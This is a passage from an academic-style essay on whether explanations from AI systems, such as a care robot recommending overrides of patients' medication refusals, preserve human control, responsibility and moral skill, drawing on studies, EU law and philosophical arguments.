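A nurse who departs from the robot just as often, but only when its explanation reveals a mistake, also has a share of 47% if she corrects wrong overrides and wrong acceptances at the same rate. This is because the formula uses only how often each choice goes with each recommendation. It gives the highest possible score to someone who ignores the robot and tosses a coin. So a person can have a larger share without having control for reasons. The tracking condition requires that the person would have chosen differently if the situation had differed in a morally important way. The nurse with the die fails this condition because she would have thrown the same number whether her patient was dizzy or delirious.

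A low share is more informative. A careful nurse might agree with every recommendation for a week because they were all good, and score 0 without giving up any control. But Douer and Meyer define the share as an average over many decisions, and no robot is right about every refusal. If a nurse still scores close to 0 after a year, she is either missing the robot's mistakes or not acting on them.

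A larger share can also make decisions worse. Douer and Meyer tested their measure on 60 students who sorted rectangles into "intact" and "defective" by length, with advice from a more accurate or a less accurate classification system. When the students could tell the rectangles apart well and the system could not, their share was 85%, close to the best share of 87%. But when the students were poor judges and the system was good, they took 46% when the best share was 12%, so they would have done better to follow the advice. The task had no moral content and the system gave no explanations, so this doesn't show how a nurse would behave. It does mean that to judge the robot's explanations, a hospital has to find out whether nurses override the recommendations that are wrong, rather than count how often they override it.

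### Whether control makes the machine unnecessary

The philosopher Scott Robbins raised a more radical doubt in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019). He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on who or what makes it, and that many uses of machine learning need no explanation. For decisions that do need one, his objection is roughly as follows.

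1. We demand explanations in order to keep control, by checking that the machine relied on acceptable considerations.
2. We can check this only if we already know which considerations are acceptable.
3. If we know that, we can write those considerations into an ordinary program, which anyone with the training can read.
4. So where we could use the explanations, we don't need machine learning, and where we need machine learning, we can't use the explanations.

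It is better to reject the third premise than the first, because recognising a bad consideration is much easier than writing down all the good ones with their proper weights. The nurse knows that a diagnosis of dementia should not cancel a refusal, but neither she nor anyone else could turn her knowledge of when to respect refusals into a program. Cave and colleagues call this moral complexity, and it makes the third premise fail in the cases for which people build moral machines. One could also reject the first premise, since explanations also help engineers to find technical faults and patients to complain. That would defend the value of explanations, but not step 1 of the argument about agency, which is about control.

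People can know which considerations matter and still be unable to write the rules by hand. They know that snow has nothing to do with whether an animal is a wolf, but they can't write out the rules for recognising a wolf in a photograph. If an explanation highlights the snow, that is enough for them to reject the software. Similarly, hospital staff may be certain that a patient's distress matters and still need machine learning to detect distress in a voice.

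The second premise is also too strong. Suppose an explanation mentions that the patient had visitors this afternoon. The nurse has never thought of visits as relevant to a refusal, but now it occurs to her that this patient is often upset after her son leaves, and that it might be kinder to ask her again in an hour. The nurse works out whether visits are an acceptable consideration when she reads the explanation, without having had them on a list beforehand.

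Robbins is still right about some systems. If a recommendation depends on a pattern in several hundred sensor readings that people have no word for, the nurse can't call the pattern acceptable or unacceptable, and seeing it gives her no control. The replies to his objection also depend heavily on who receives the explanation. An explanation gives control to a nurse who can recognise a bad moral reason or think through an unfamiliar one, but a nurse who can't would gain much less from it.

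### Two experiments with people and explaining machines

In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) report an experiment run in the Netherlands in 2020, in which seven health professionals played through a simulated pandemic. They had to send sixteen patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, but there were too few beds and patients got worse as they waited. The professionals first worked alone. In the second round, software advised them. In the third, it passed the moral dilemmas to them and handled the other patients. In the last, it made every decision itself, using values they had stated in a questionnaire. The software offered explanations in all three rounds in which it was used.

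The participants did not use the explanations much. One remarked that reading a single explanation would mean missing three other patients. When asked later, they called the explanations important, so what people say about explanations is a poor guide to whether they read them. They felt sufficiently in control when they made the decisions themselves, and they valued being able to overrule the software. All of them were uncomfortable in the round in which they could not overrule it, although some understood its decisions well.

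When the software's advice differed from their own view, many took this as a sign to change their minds. They assumed the advice represented what doctors generally decide, and one said that "all those other doctors probably know best". In fact, it came from ten people without medical expertise whom the researchers had asked to assign care to the same patients. One participant said he disregarded the explanations because he thought the advice came from doctors. A single sentence about where the advice came from might have given these professionals more control than any explanation of an individual recommendation. But the study can't show what the explanations added, because it had seven participants, a fixed order of rounds and no version of the software without explanations.

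Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, made that comparison with 72 participants, mostly young and highly educated. Each supervised two firefighting robots in a simulated burning office building, with decisions such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a badly injured victim. The robot estimated how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, then either made the decision itself or passed it to the participant, who could change this allocation. One robot passed on every decision above 3.5, and the other only those above 5.0. The researchers used 4.2 as a benchmark, the point at which people in an earlier survey began to feel uncomfortable about a machine deciding.

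All participants saw the situation, the options, the allocation and the estimated sensitivity. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw how much each feature of the situation had contributed to the estimate, calculated with SHAP. A third saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option instead of the feature contributions.

The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on Verhagen and colleagues' measure of meaningful human control (p = 0.17). The robot's autonomy did have a significant effect. The average score was 51% with the robot that passed more decisions to the person and 47% with the other. Explanations may still have made a difference that the measure missed, because the researchers scored five components, including involvement and understanding of the robot, and took the lowest as the result. An explanation that improved one component would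 leave the score unchanged if another was lower. But the lowest component was most often understanding of the robot, which explanations should improve.

Participants' behaviour is more encouraging. Those who saw the possible consequences took more decisions back from the robot than the other two groups. With the more autonomous robot, the difference grew once sensitivity passed about 4.1, near the point where the researchers thought a person should step in. So these participants intervened more where more was at stake, unlike the nurse with the die. However, the overall association between explanation and behaviour was weak. Across all groups, participants took back only 27% of the sensitive decisions that the researchers thought they should have taken from the more autonomous robot.

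It is also doubtful whether the successful explanations were explanations in the sense of this debate. The researchers wrote the lists of consequences by hand before the study, and the robot did not use them to estimate sensitivity. It used a formula with inputs such as the number of victims and the temperature. The lists described what was at stake in the decision, but not how the robot had classified it. The feature contributions did describe the robot's calculation, but participants who saw them behaved much like those who saw neither kind of explanation. A printed card listing the risks of each option might have worked as well as the robot's explanation. For the ward, the experiment gives some support for reminding nurses what an override can do to a patient, but little for showing them the weights behind it.

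### The control of the person decided about

So far, this section has considered only the nurse's control. The patient also has a stake in the decision, and an explanation on the nurse's screen doesn't help her unless someone passes it on. To have control, she would need to be able to refuse, object and have someone reconsider. European law gives people some of these powers, and it treats the person who operates a system separately from the person the system affects.

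Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, including one for explicit consent, but a person who has consented can still demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

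The word "solely" seems to exempt the hospital, because a nurse signs every override. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of human involvement in AI systems, interprets Article 22 as requiring a human to take part in the decision, and notes that someone who rubber-stamps the output formally meets this requirement without providing meaningful oversight. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this exemption in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A robot's recommendation looks similar when nurses almost always confirm it, but this is only an analogy, because the court did not rule on hospitals.

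The Court ruled on explanations in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court ruled that the customer could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

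"Actually applied" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful, so a fluent rationale that hides what decided the case would not be enough. The Court's suggestion about different data describes a counterfactual explanation, which could still point the patient to her missed doses and omit her diagnosis. The Court connected the right to an explanation with the right to contest the decision. In this part of the law, a person's control comes from other powers that an explanation helps her use, above all the power to require a human to reconsider the case.

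Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence and one's own judgement. Article 26 adds that whoever uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions cover most of what the nurse needs besides an explanation, although a law cannot make her ward less busy.

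Article 86 gives the affected person a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it still applies if a nurse signed the decision.

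An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. These duties, which include Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it covers only systems listed in Annex III and depends on the same classification, so it will probably be of little use before December 2027.

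Annex III lists software for emergency triage, so if a hospital used a system like the one in the Dutch simulation, a patient whom it sent home could ask for an explanation under Article 86. That article doesn't cover a care robot that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, and its patients would have to rely on the GDPR. Patients can use any of these rights only if they know there is something to ask about, and a woman whose tablet has been put in her soup may not know that anyone has overridden her.

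## Whether an explanation makes a person responsible

Suppose the nurse confirms the override. The patient eats the soup with the tablet in it, gets up dizzy in the night, falls and breaks her hip. According to step 2 of the argument, whoever controls a decision remains responsible for it and keeps her agency. Whether this is true here depends on what "responsible" means, because the patient's daughter could want several different things from the nurse.

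The daughter could be angry with the nurse. If her anger would be fitting, the nurse is accountable, which is what moral responsibility usually means in this debate. The daughter could also ask for the nurse's reasons. A person is answerable for a decision if she can give her reasons for it and ought to regret it if those reasons were bad. Or the daughter could sue. Legal liability can fall on people who did nothing wrong, as when a law makes the registered keeper of a car pay for any damage the car causes. So the hospital may owe the patient money even if nobody there deserves blame, and the daughter could receive that money without learning why her mother's refusal counted for so little.

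### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when someone seems to be answerable for a harm, but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines create such gaps because they take control away from their makers and users.

The maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user along with the instructions. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects that. In a hypothetical case, a vehicle on Mars films the ground it crosses, stores each image with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and steers by these records. It drives into a hole, though the technician on Earth gave no such command. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the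 vehicle acted on data it collected after landing. Neither of them could have predicted the accident, so Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold them responsible.

He thinks better engineering would not solve the problem. Some machines, such as lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower, learn by trial and error while people are using them. To improve, they must sometimes try things that turn out badly. He also doesn't expect much from human supervisors, because a machine may work too fast for them or have information they lack. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas would be unnecessary if a pathologist could check every result.

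These examples show that even if nobody is responsible for a particular mistake, someone may be responsible for putting the machine where it could make one. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer who fails to warn buyers about such lifts might be responsible for selling them. Similarly, a hospital that lets a robot learn by trial and error on frail patients takes a foreseeable risk, even if it can't foresee which patient will be harmed. The care robot also differs from the cancer program because a nurse at the bedside knows things about the patient that are not in the robot's data. The responsibility gap is most plausible where a machine acts alone, so an obvious remedy is to have a person make the final decision.

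### Herbert and April

Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith (2022) defend this remedy in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, but argue that it often fails unless the person also gets an explanation. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, has to fill an important management post using software that ranks the applicants. One applicant is April, a Black woman. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

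1. When a decision can seriously wrong someone, there should be a person who can bear responsibility for it.
2. If software makes the decision alone, there is often no such person, so a human should make the final decision.
3. A person is responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know what she is doing under the relevant description.
4. Someone who decides with the help of software is often not in a position to know this without an explanation of its recommendation.
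5. So the human who makes the final decision often needs an explanation in order to be responsible for it.

Baum and colleagues give two arguments for the first premise. The first is that people who know that others may blame them have an incentive to decide carefully. The second is that if the software rejected April because of her race and gender, justice seems to require that somebody admit the wrong and make amends. They compare April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster, who has nobody to blame. Many people helped to build and run the system that harmed April, so it is hard to accept that she has nobody to blame either. The comparison supports the premise less strongly than the point about incentives does, because April may reasonably want a culprit even if everyone involved did their best.

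If the software decided alone, April could try to blame its developers or the manager who bought it. They would be indirectly responsible if an earlier fault of theirs, such as careless testing, led to her rejection. Baum and colleagues think blaming them this way often fails. So many people contribute to such a system that it is hard to say whose fault an error was, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. Developers often lack data on attributes such as sexual orientation, so they can't easily test for bias against them. The software might also be the least biased that anyone could build and still treat a few applicants unfairly, in which case nobody did wrong by building it. These are good reasons not to rely on indirect responsibility alone, but they don't excuse a company that could have compared how its software ranks matched applications and never tried.

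The third premise is the epistemic condition on responsibility, and its last words matter. Suppose someone turns on a light and, because of a freak fault in the wiring, electrocutes her neighbour. "Turning on the light" and "electrocuting the neighbour" describe the same act, but she could have known only that she was turning on the light, so she is not to blame for the death. Similarly, Herbert may be responsible for rejecting April without being responsible for discriminating against her.

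Suppose he rejects April because the software recommended it, and the software recommended it because it is biased against Black women. A trustworthy body has accredited the software, so he has good grounds to think it fair. He knows he is rejecting April, but he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her. According to Baum and colleagues, he is therefore not responsible for the discrimination.

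Baum and colleagues then make Herbert's situation worse by having him disagree with the software. He has read the ten best applications himself and puts April among the top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a foreign language and a period of work abroad. The software leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which would make those strengths a reason not to hire her. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell which, and he can't weigh the software's reasons against his own, so his choice is arbitrary either way. He doesn't know whether he would wrong April by following the software or harm his company by ignoring it. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not directly responsible for his decision.

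"Arbitrary" is too strong for many cases like this. Baum and colleagues concede that Herbert could sometimes go by the software's track record, though it may be no better than his own, and a company seldom finds out how the people it rejected would have done. He could also phone April's last employer, or ask her how long she means to stay. People often decide responsibly without knowing everything that matters. A doctor who can't tell which of two infections a patient has, for example, has a good reason to treat the more dangerous one first. Herbert's real difficulty is that he can't examine the only evidence against April.

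Disagreements between Herbert and the software matter even if they are rare. Baum and colleagues are right that the software can do most good by changing his mind when he is wrong, and that he can't use it well for this if he has no idea why it disagrees with him. But they overstate their case when they say the software is pointless where it merely agrees with him, because agreement from an independent source can rightly make him more confident, as a second doctor's opinion would.

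To settle a disagreement, Herbert has to find out where it comes from. He and the software may be working from different facts, such as how long April has worked in the field, which he can check in her file. Or they may have the same facts but treat them differently. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The software treats the bribe as cancelling the merit of the degree and also as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees that the degree no longer counts, but he thinks a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company. He would learn from a counterfactual explanation that the software would have recommended April without the bribe, but he would still have to guess whether the bribe cancelled her degree, counted against her directly, or both. A reason explanation would list the main considerations with their weights and show which count for or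 against April and which only strengthen or cancel others. This is why Baum and colleagues think reason explanations suit the purpose best.

The example also shows that a person can be responsible for a bad decision. If Herbert reads the explanation and shortlists April because of her mother's connections, he knows what he is doing and others can rightly blame him. This assumes the explanation is faithful, because if it hid the software's bias, he would be as ignorant as before.

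Baum and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their argument. A self-driving car may have no time to hand an emergency over to a person, let alone explain it. If such cars were clearly safer than human drivers, it could be right to use them and accept a responsibility gap. They don't extend this to autonomous weapons because they consider the stakes too high. Film recommendations may discriminate too, but they matter too little for anyone to take responsibility for each one.

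Another limit concerns proxies, innocent-looking facts that together indicate something like race. The software might never use April's race but mark her down for her college, hobbies and postcode. An explanation that listed these might make Herbert wonder whether the college is historically Black, and he could then compare how the software ranked similar applicants. He might never be sure, but Baum and colleagues claim only that he would be in a position to know that rejecting her may well be discriminatory. That is enough to blame him for taking the risk if he rejects her, though knowingly discriminating against her would be worse.

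### Blame without power

Baum and colleagues say that keeping a person in charge has the advantage of providing "at least one easily detectable and plausible candidate" for direct responsibility. They mention the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and call the operator who was supposed to intervene the most salient candidate, though not the only one.

Elish (2019) warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people may wrongly attribute responsibility for an accident to someone who had limited control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. A column in The Observer on her work gives as examples the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the Air France pilots and the safety driver in the Uber car.

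An explanation can add to the evidence against such a person. The hospital's records might show that the explanation was on the nurse's screen for eleven seconds before she pressed "Confirm", but not that she had nineteen other refusals to deal with that evening. The managers who set her workload and the company that built the robot can point to these records, and may see no need to look further.

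Baum and colleagues have a good reply. The epistemic condition is only one requirement for responsibility, and a person who lacks the time or authority to act on an explanation fails another, which is control. Their argument is about when blame is fitting, whereas in a moral crumple zone people blame someone when it isn't. They also allow that companies may share the blame, and note that a person who sees many of a system's recommendations is well placed to notice its developers' mistakes. Explanations can therefore still help to make people responsible, but moral crumple zones are a reason not to infer that someone is responsible just because she received one. To be fair to its nurses, a hospital could record how much time each nurse had and whether she could have refused, and check those records before blaming anyone.

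### Whether Herbert was to blame already

One can also object that Herbert was never as innocent as Baum and colleagues suppose. In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) argue that a person who endorses a recommendation without knowing the reasons behind it acts as an instrument of the system. They think moral duties hold between people who share reasons and could imagine trading places. For instance, a bank employee assessing a loan application should treat the applicant as she could demand to be treated if she were the applicant herself.

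If Herbert likewise owes April a decision based on reasons he understands, he wrongs her as soon as he relies on the unexplained ranking, even if the ranking happens to be fair. He would then be blameworthy before anyone gave him an explanation. The explanation would help him do his duty, but it would not make him responsible, because he would already be responsible without it.

Baum and colleagues can cite the accreditation. People often rely on instruments they can't explain, and a nurse wrongs nobody by trusting a laboratory's blood test. But a blood test only reports a fact, whereas ranking applicants also involves a judgement about what should count. Accreditation has also become a weaker excuse since 2022, because a manager who has heard of the unstated influences that Arcuschin and colleagues found in language models should be harder to reassure.

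The excuse is weakest in the version of the story where Herbert and the software disagree. He knows that such systems can have hidden biases, and the ranking contradicts his own careful reading. If he drops April anyway, he knowingly takes a risk with her application, even though he could have kept her on the list as a fourth candidate.

The best reply is that a person can be responsible for an act under one description but not under another. Herbert may be to blame for relying on the software recklessly without being to blame for discriminating. Similarly, a driver who shuts his eyes for a few seconds and hits nobody is at fault for driving carelessly, but not for a death. This reply works, but it makes the conclusion more modest. An explanation often changes what a person is responsible for, from carelessness to a wrong he was in a position to recognise, and does not always make an innocent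 person responsible.

This also means that Herbert can't avoid blame by switching the explanations off. On Baum and colleagues' own account, people can be indirectly responsible for what they do in ignorance if the ignorance is their fault, so explanations aren't the only source of his responsibility.

### Seeing what an explanation shows

The epistemic condition requires only that a person be in a position to know what she is doing. Suppose the explanation lists April's college, hobbies and postcode, and Herbert sees no problem because he has never heard that hiring software can discriminate through such details. If having the information on his screen put him in a position to know, others may blame him for missing something he had no means of noticing. If being in that position also requires the ability to interpret the information, the explanation has not made him responsible.

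Baum and colleagues accept that Herbert needs the ability. They think the explanation works if he has enough background knowledge and is aware of the danger. If he lacks these, he may not be responsible for discriminating, but perhaps someone else is indirectly responsible for not ensuring that he could do his job competently. This reply is slightly awkward, because they wanted a person in charge to avoid relying on indirect responsibility, which so often fails. But it is usually easier to find out who should have trained Herbert than who caused one output of a complex system. The danger of biased hiring software is also well known, so whoever failed to warn him can hardly claim the result was unforeseeable.

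Someone who has all the facts but lacks moral skill is a harder case. The care robot might explain that it gives the patient's refusal little weight because she has dementia. A nurse could understand this explanation and see nothing wrong, because after years of confirming recommendations she no longer thinks to ask whether this patient understands this medicine. For Baum and colleagues, the epistemic condition covers the moral significance of an act as well as its consequences. If the nurse can no longer see that significance, she may not be in a position to know that she is wronging the patient. One could reply that she is at fault for letting her judgement decline, or the hospital for organising her work in this way, but then something other than the explanation makes them responsible.

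Step 2 therefore depends on the steps about skill. An explanation that makes a nurse responsible in her first year on the ward might not do so in her tenth, even if the robot, the patient's refusal and the words on the screen are the same.

### What people owe to those they decide about

Baum and colleagues think Herbert needs an explanation so that he can know what he is doing. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh thinks this covers only half of responsibility. His paper *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019) starts from two conditions he finds in Aristotle. A responsible person must control what she does and must not be ignorant of it. Aristotle counts not knowing the instrument one is using as a kind of ignorance. A judge is ignorant in this way if she bases a sentence on a program's estimate that someone will reoffend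 without knowing how the program reached it. Coeckelbergh calls such reliance at least problematic, and possibly a blameworthy attempt to offload responsibility.

Coeckelbergh calls the people affected by a decision responsibility patients, and they may demand reasons for what happens to them. A judge who can't say why the program recommended a longer sentence therefore fails both because she doesn't know what she is doing and because she has no answer for the prisoner. Coeckelbergh suggests that the duty to answer may be the primary justification for making systems explainable. On this view, the system's output is only material for an explanation that one person gives another. A good answer need only include what the other person wants and needs to know, rather than everything that contributed to the decision, so he recommends asking the people affected what kind of explanation they want.

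On this view, explanations matter even when they come too late to help the person deciding. Herbert needs an explanation before he decides, but April could get hers a week later and from someone else. She might want it even if Herbert and the software had agreed about her. The hospital could likewise owe the patient's daughter an account of how the robot treats refusals, although no nurse could have known it that evening. Where decisions come so fast that people can only ask "Why?" too late, as in high-frequency trading, Coeckelbergh thinks society should reconsider whether to automate them so fully. Baum and colleagues are more willing to accept the resulting gap, at least for cars that drive better than people.

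However, a person can be answerable for a decision without being accountable for it. Baum and colleagues consider the proposal that April needs only someone who can give reasons and express regret, and they reply that a victim of discrimination should also have someone it is fitting to resent. An answer can also be false. A nurse who relied on an unfaithful rationale would mislead the daughter in good faith. She would do better to admit that she followed the recommendation and doesn't know what produced it. So the relational view gives people a strong reason to ask for faithful explanations, but it does not show that an explanation makes anyone a fitting target of blame.

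### Feeling responsible and being responsible

Attributed responsibility, the responsibility people ascribe to themselves or others, differs from actual responsibility. A nurse can deserve blame and feel no responsibility, or feel terrible about something that was not her fault. Questionnaires can measure only attributed responsibility, but it still matters for step 2, because human agency includes the willingness to answer for what is done, and someone who feels that a decision was not hers may be less willing to answer for it.

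*Don't blame me*, the study of drone oversight published in February 2026, measured this feeling in 274 people recruited online. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble. Six possible actions then appeared on the screen, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated support system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, which left six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

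The number of available actions had a clear effect on these ratings (H = 98.87, p < 0.001, where H is a statistic that grows as the groups' ratings diverge). People with a single action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and the other three groups did not differ significantly. Limiting people to a single action was also the only restriction that improved performance, as this group made better and faster decisions in the first nine videos.

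Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. According to the abstract, the same was true of the AI system, but the results section gives a significant overall effect (H = 11.35, p < 0.01), with a difference between the group that had one action and the group that had six. Participants held the system and its developer about equally responsible, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people treated the AI as a moral agent. These ratings don't necessarily show this, because people also say that a storm was responsible for a crash, and the questionnaire's main statements did not distinguish causing a crash from deserving blame for it.

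The support system gave no explanations, so the experiment can't show whether explanations make overseers feel more responsible. It does illustrate that people can feel more responsible without having more control. No participant could have prevented the drone crash in the last video, but those with six actions felt more responsible for it than those with one, presumably because they did not know that all their options were useless.

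The researchers warn designers against pseudo-choices, which give people options but no way to prevent the harm. Their results suggest that such choices could make people feel responsible, since they found no difference between having two available actions and having six. If a hospital added a "Review later" button that did nothing to stop the soup from going up, its nurses might well feel responsible for overrides they could not prevent.

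## What moral skill is and why its loss would matter

Step 3 of the argument is that moral judgement is a skill people maintain through practice. If this is false, a nurse could confirm the robot's recommendations for ten years and still judge a refusal as well as she did on her first day, so there would be no loss of skill for explanations to slow. Even if it is true, we still need to know which of her abilities would fade, and why a hospital should care if the robot judges well without her.

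### Vallor on moral deskilling

Sociologists call it deskilling when technology makes a trade's skills redundant, as automated machine tools did with machinists' skills. Vallor (2013) applied the idea to ethics in *The Future of Military Virtue*, and in 2015 she extended it to new media and care robots.

Her account comes from Aristotle, for whom a virtue is a settled state of character that people acquire by habit. An honest person wants to tell the truth and has learned whom to tell, when, and how much to say. Moral skill is this kind of know-how. Someone can have it without being virtuous if she uses it unreliably or only when it makes her look good. But without it, even a person who sincerely wants to do well will fail. Because virtue requires moral skill, anything that erodes the skill also endangers the virtue.

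People acquire moral skill by making moral decisions repeatedly. They need good examples to follow at the start, and correction from people who already decide well. Vallor gives the example of an officer who supervises an automated defence against cyberattacks and must approve or refuse each counterstrike. She can do this competently only if she knows what a proportionate response looks like, and she can learn that only by deciding many such cases herself. But the system now makes those decisions, so neither she nor anyone else gets the practice. This would be true even if the system's decisions were good, and requiring human approval for every strike would not help.

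Supervisors of weapons also lack time. Some systems give the operator a fraction of a second to veto an attack, and militaries plan for one person to oversee dozens or hundreds of drones. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, likewise expects soldiers to slacken and eventually lose the ethics they normally acquire by repetition on the job. Rebera and Wood (2025), however, argue that martial virtues still matter in modern war, and cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine. Those pilots are good evidence that a soldier can exercise moral skill far from the battlefield, but weaker evidence about Vallor's worry, because a pilot who steers a drone to its target still makes the decision that an autonomous weapon would make for him.

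Of Vallor's examples, care robots are the closest to the ward. *Rituals and Machines* (2019) recounts her view that a good carer knows both what a patient needs and how to provide it in a way that comforts her. Nurses learn the second part only from experience with patients, so a robot that cared for patients as well as nurses do would take away their chances to learn it. Vallor does not conclude that hospitals should keep robots out, because a robot that took over the most exhausting tasks could give nurses more time to talk to patients, which might make them better carers.

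Vallor makes similar suggestions for soldiers. Software could point out morally important features of a battlefield, or show officers how well their past decisions fit the norms of restraint. She calls such gains moral upskilling, and she treats the effect of any particular technology as an empirical question. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, she warns against assuming that the gains will come by themselves. Automation has often led to new kinds of skilled work, but she thinks present economic and political conditions may break that pattern.

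### The parts of moral skill

A nurse's moral skill involves feeling as well as noticing, judging and acting. Unease may make her look again at a bowl of soup, and sympathy may keep her at the bedside after her shift ends. A machine can take over some of these parts and leave others to her.

People often settle a moral question through what they notice, before they deliberate. *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) retells a story by the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre, whose sniper team was watching the Afghanistan-Pakistan border in 2004. A girl of five or six came up the trail with some goats and reported the team's position to Taliban fighters. Under the laws of war she counted as a combatant, so a list of the soldiers' legal options would have included shooting her. When they discussed the failed mission afterwards, nobody even mentioned the possibility. Their skill lay in seeing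 her as a child, so they did not need to weigh her life against the mission.

Schuster and Lazar (2024) argue in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation* that allocating attention well is itself a moral skill. They focus on recommender systems, which select what people see on online platforms by predicting what will engage them. Such systems could in principle help people find what matters when there is too much information, but Schuster and Lazar think that, as companies now design them, they tend to interfere with people's ability to attend to what is morally relevant. Vallor's example of new media also concerns attention, particularly the habit of following several media at once.

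The care robot directs attention too, although nobody built it to keep nurses engaged. Its screen lists the refusals that need a decision, so a busy nurse will go to those patients and may walk past a woman who never refuses her tablets but hides them under her pillow. Wood and Rebera (2026) observe in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that something important can stop a person even when she is not looking for it. Their example is a soldier who is bathing when an enemy sees him. Targeting software might correctly classify him as a lawful target and miss what would make a human hesitate. They contend that no machine could have this sensitivity. Their example doesn't establish that, because engineers could train software to recognise bathers. But the engineers would have to think of that case in advance, while a person can notice something that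 nobody anticipated.

Judging is the part the robot takes over most directly, because its recommendation is a judgement the nurse no longer has to form. Feeling is different. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines*, a defence of machines that make moral decisions, suggests that such machines may decide well without emotions. That may be true, but the nurse's emotions still matter as long as she needs them to notice things. If the robot handles every painful conversation about a refusal, she may stop feeling the unease that used to make her check.

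If the robot only recommends, the nurse still has to act, but she now needs less patience to persuade a patient and more courage to contradict a machine that her managers trust, perhaps by waking a consultant at night. Humanising Machine Intelligence's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence*, the plan for a research project at the Australian National University, proposes an experiment that would test this part of moral skill, acting on one's judgement. Participants would make the moral decisions in a task themselves, share them with a machine, or leave them to it entirely, and would then get an opportunity to cheat. If those who had left the decisions to the machine cheated more, the result would be worrying, but it would not show that their judgement had declined, because most people who cheat know that they shouldn't.

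### Whether moral judgement fades like other skills

The nurse rarely gets clear feedback on her decisions, unlike someone who can check a sum within seconds or a pilot who feels the bump of a misjudged landing. A patient may sleep soundly after she wrongly confirms an override, or have a heart attack after she rightly respects a refusal, so she can't reliably judge a decision by its outcome. Her colleagues may also disagree about which decision was right.

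This is a problem for Vallor's account, because she says people need corrective feedback to acquire moral skill. A nurse who decides how to respond to a thousand refusals without being corrected may gain only confidence and speed. If the robot took over those decisions, she would lose practice that was not teaching her much. Vallor can answer that the corrections come mainly from experienced colleagues, who can explain at the next handover that a patient was frightened rather than stubborn. This is a good answer, but it implies that the robot would do most harm by ending the conversations in which nurses discuss each other's decisions, and a hospital could keep those going even if it used the robot.

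People might also be able to learn moral judgement from books. Humanising Machine Intelligence takes this possibility seriously because, although moral behaviour clearly needs practice, moral judgement might be a purely intellectual skill. If so, a nurse could maintain her judgement by reading and thinking about cases, and reason explanations would be excellent material. The project's researchers expect to reject this view because judging well requires sensitivity to what matters in a situation, which people are unlikely to develop without experience. Their argument is stronger for noticing what matters than for judging it. A student who has read about dementia may judge a written case as well as any nurse, because the writer has already picked out the relevant details.

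Moral skill may also differ from other skills in the way it disappears. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out in 1958 that it sounds absurd to say one has forgotten the difference between right and wrong, though people often forget their Latin. He explained that knowing the difference is partly caring about it, so a person who stops caring has changed rather than forgotten something. If he is right, a nurse who has confirmed overrides for years might lose her readiness to be troubled by a refusal and still give perfect answers in an ethics exam, so an exam would be a poor way to detect the loss.

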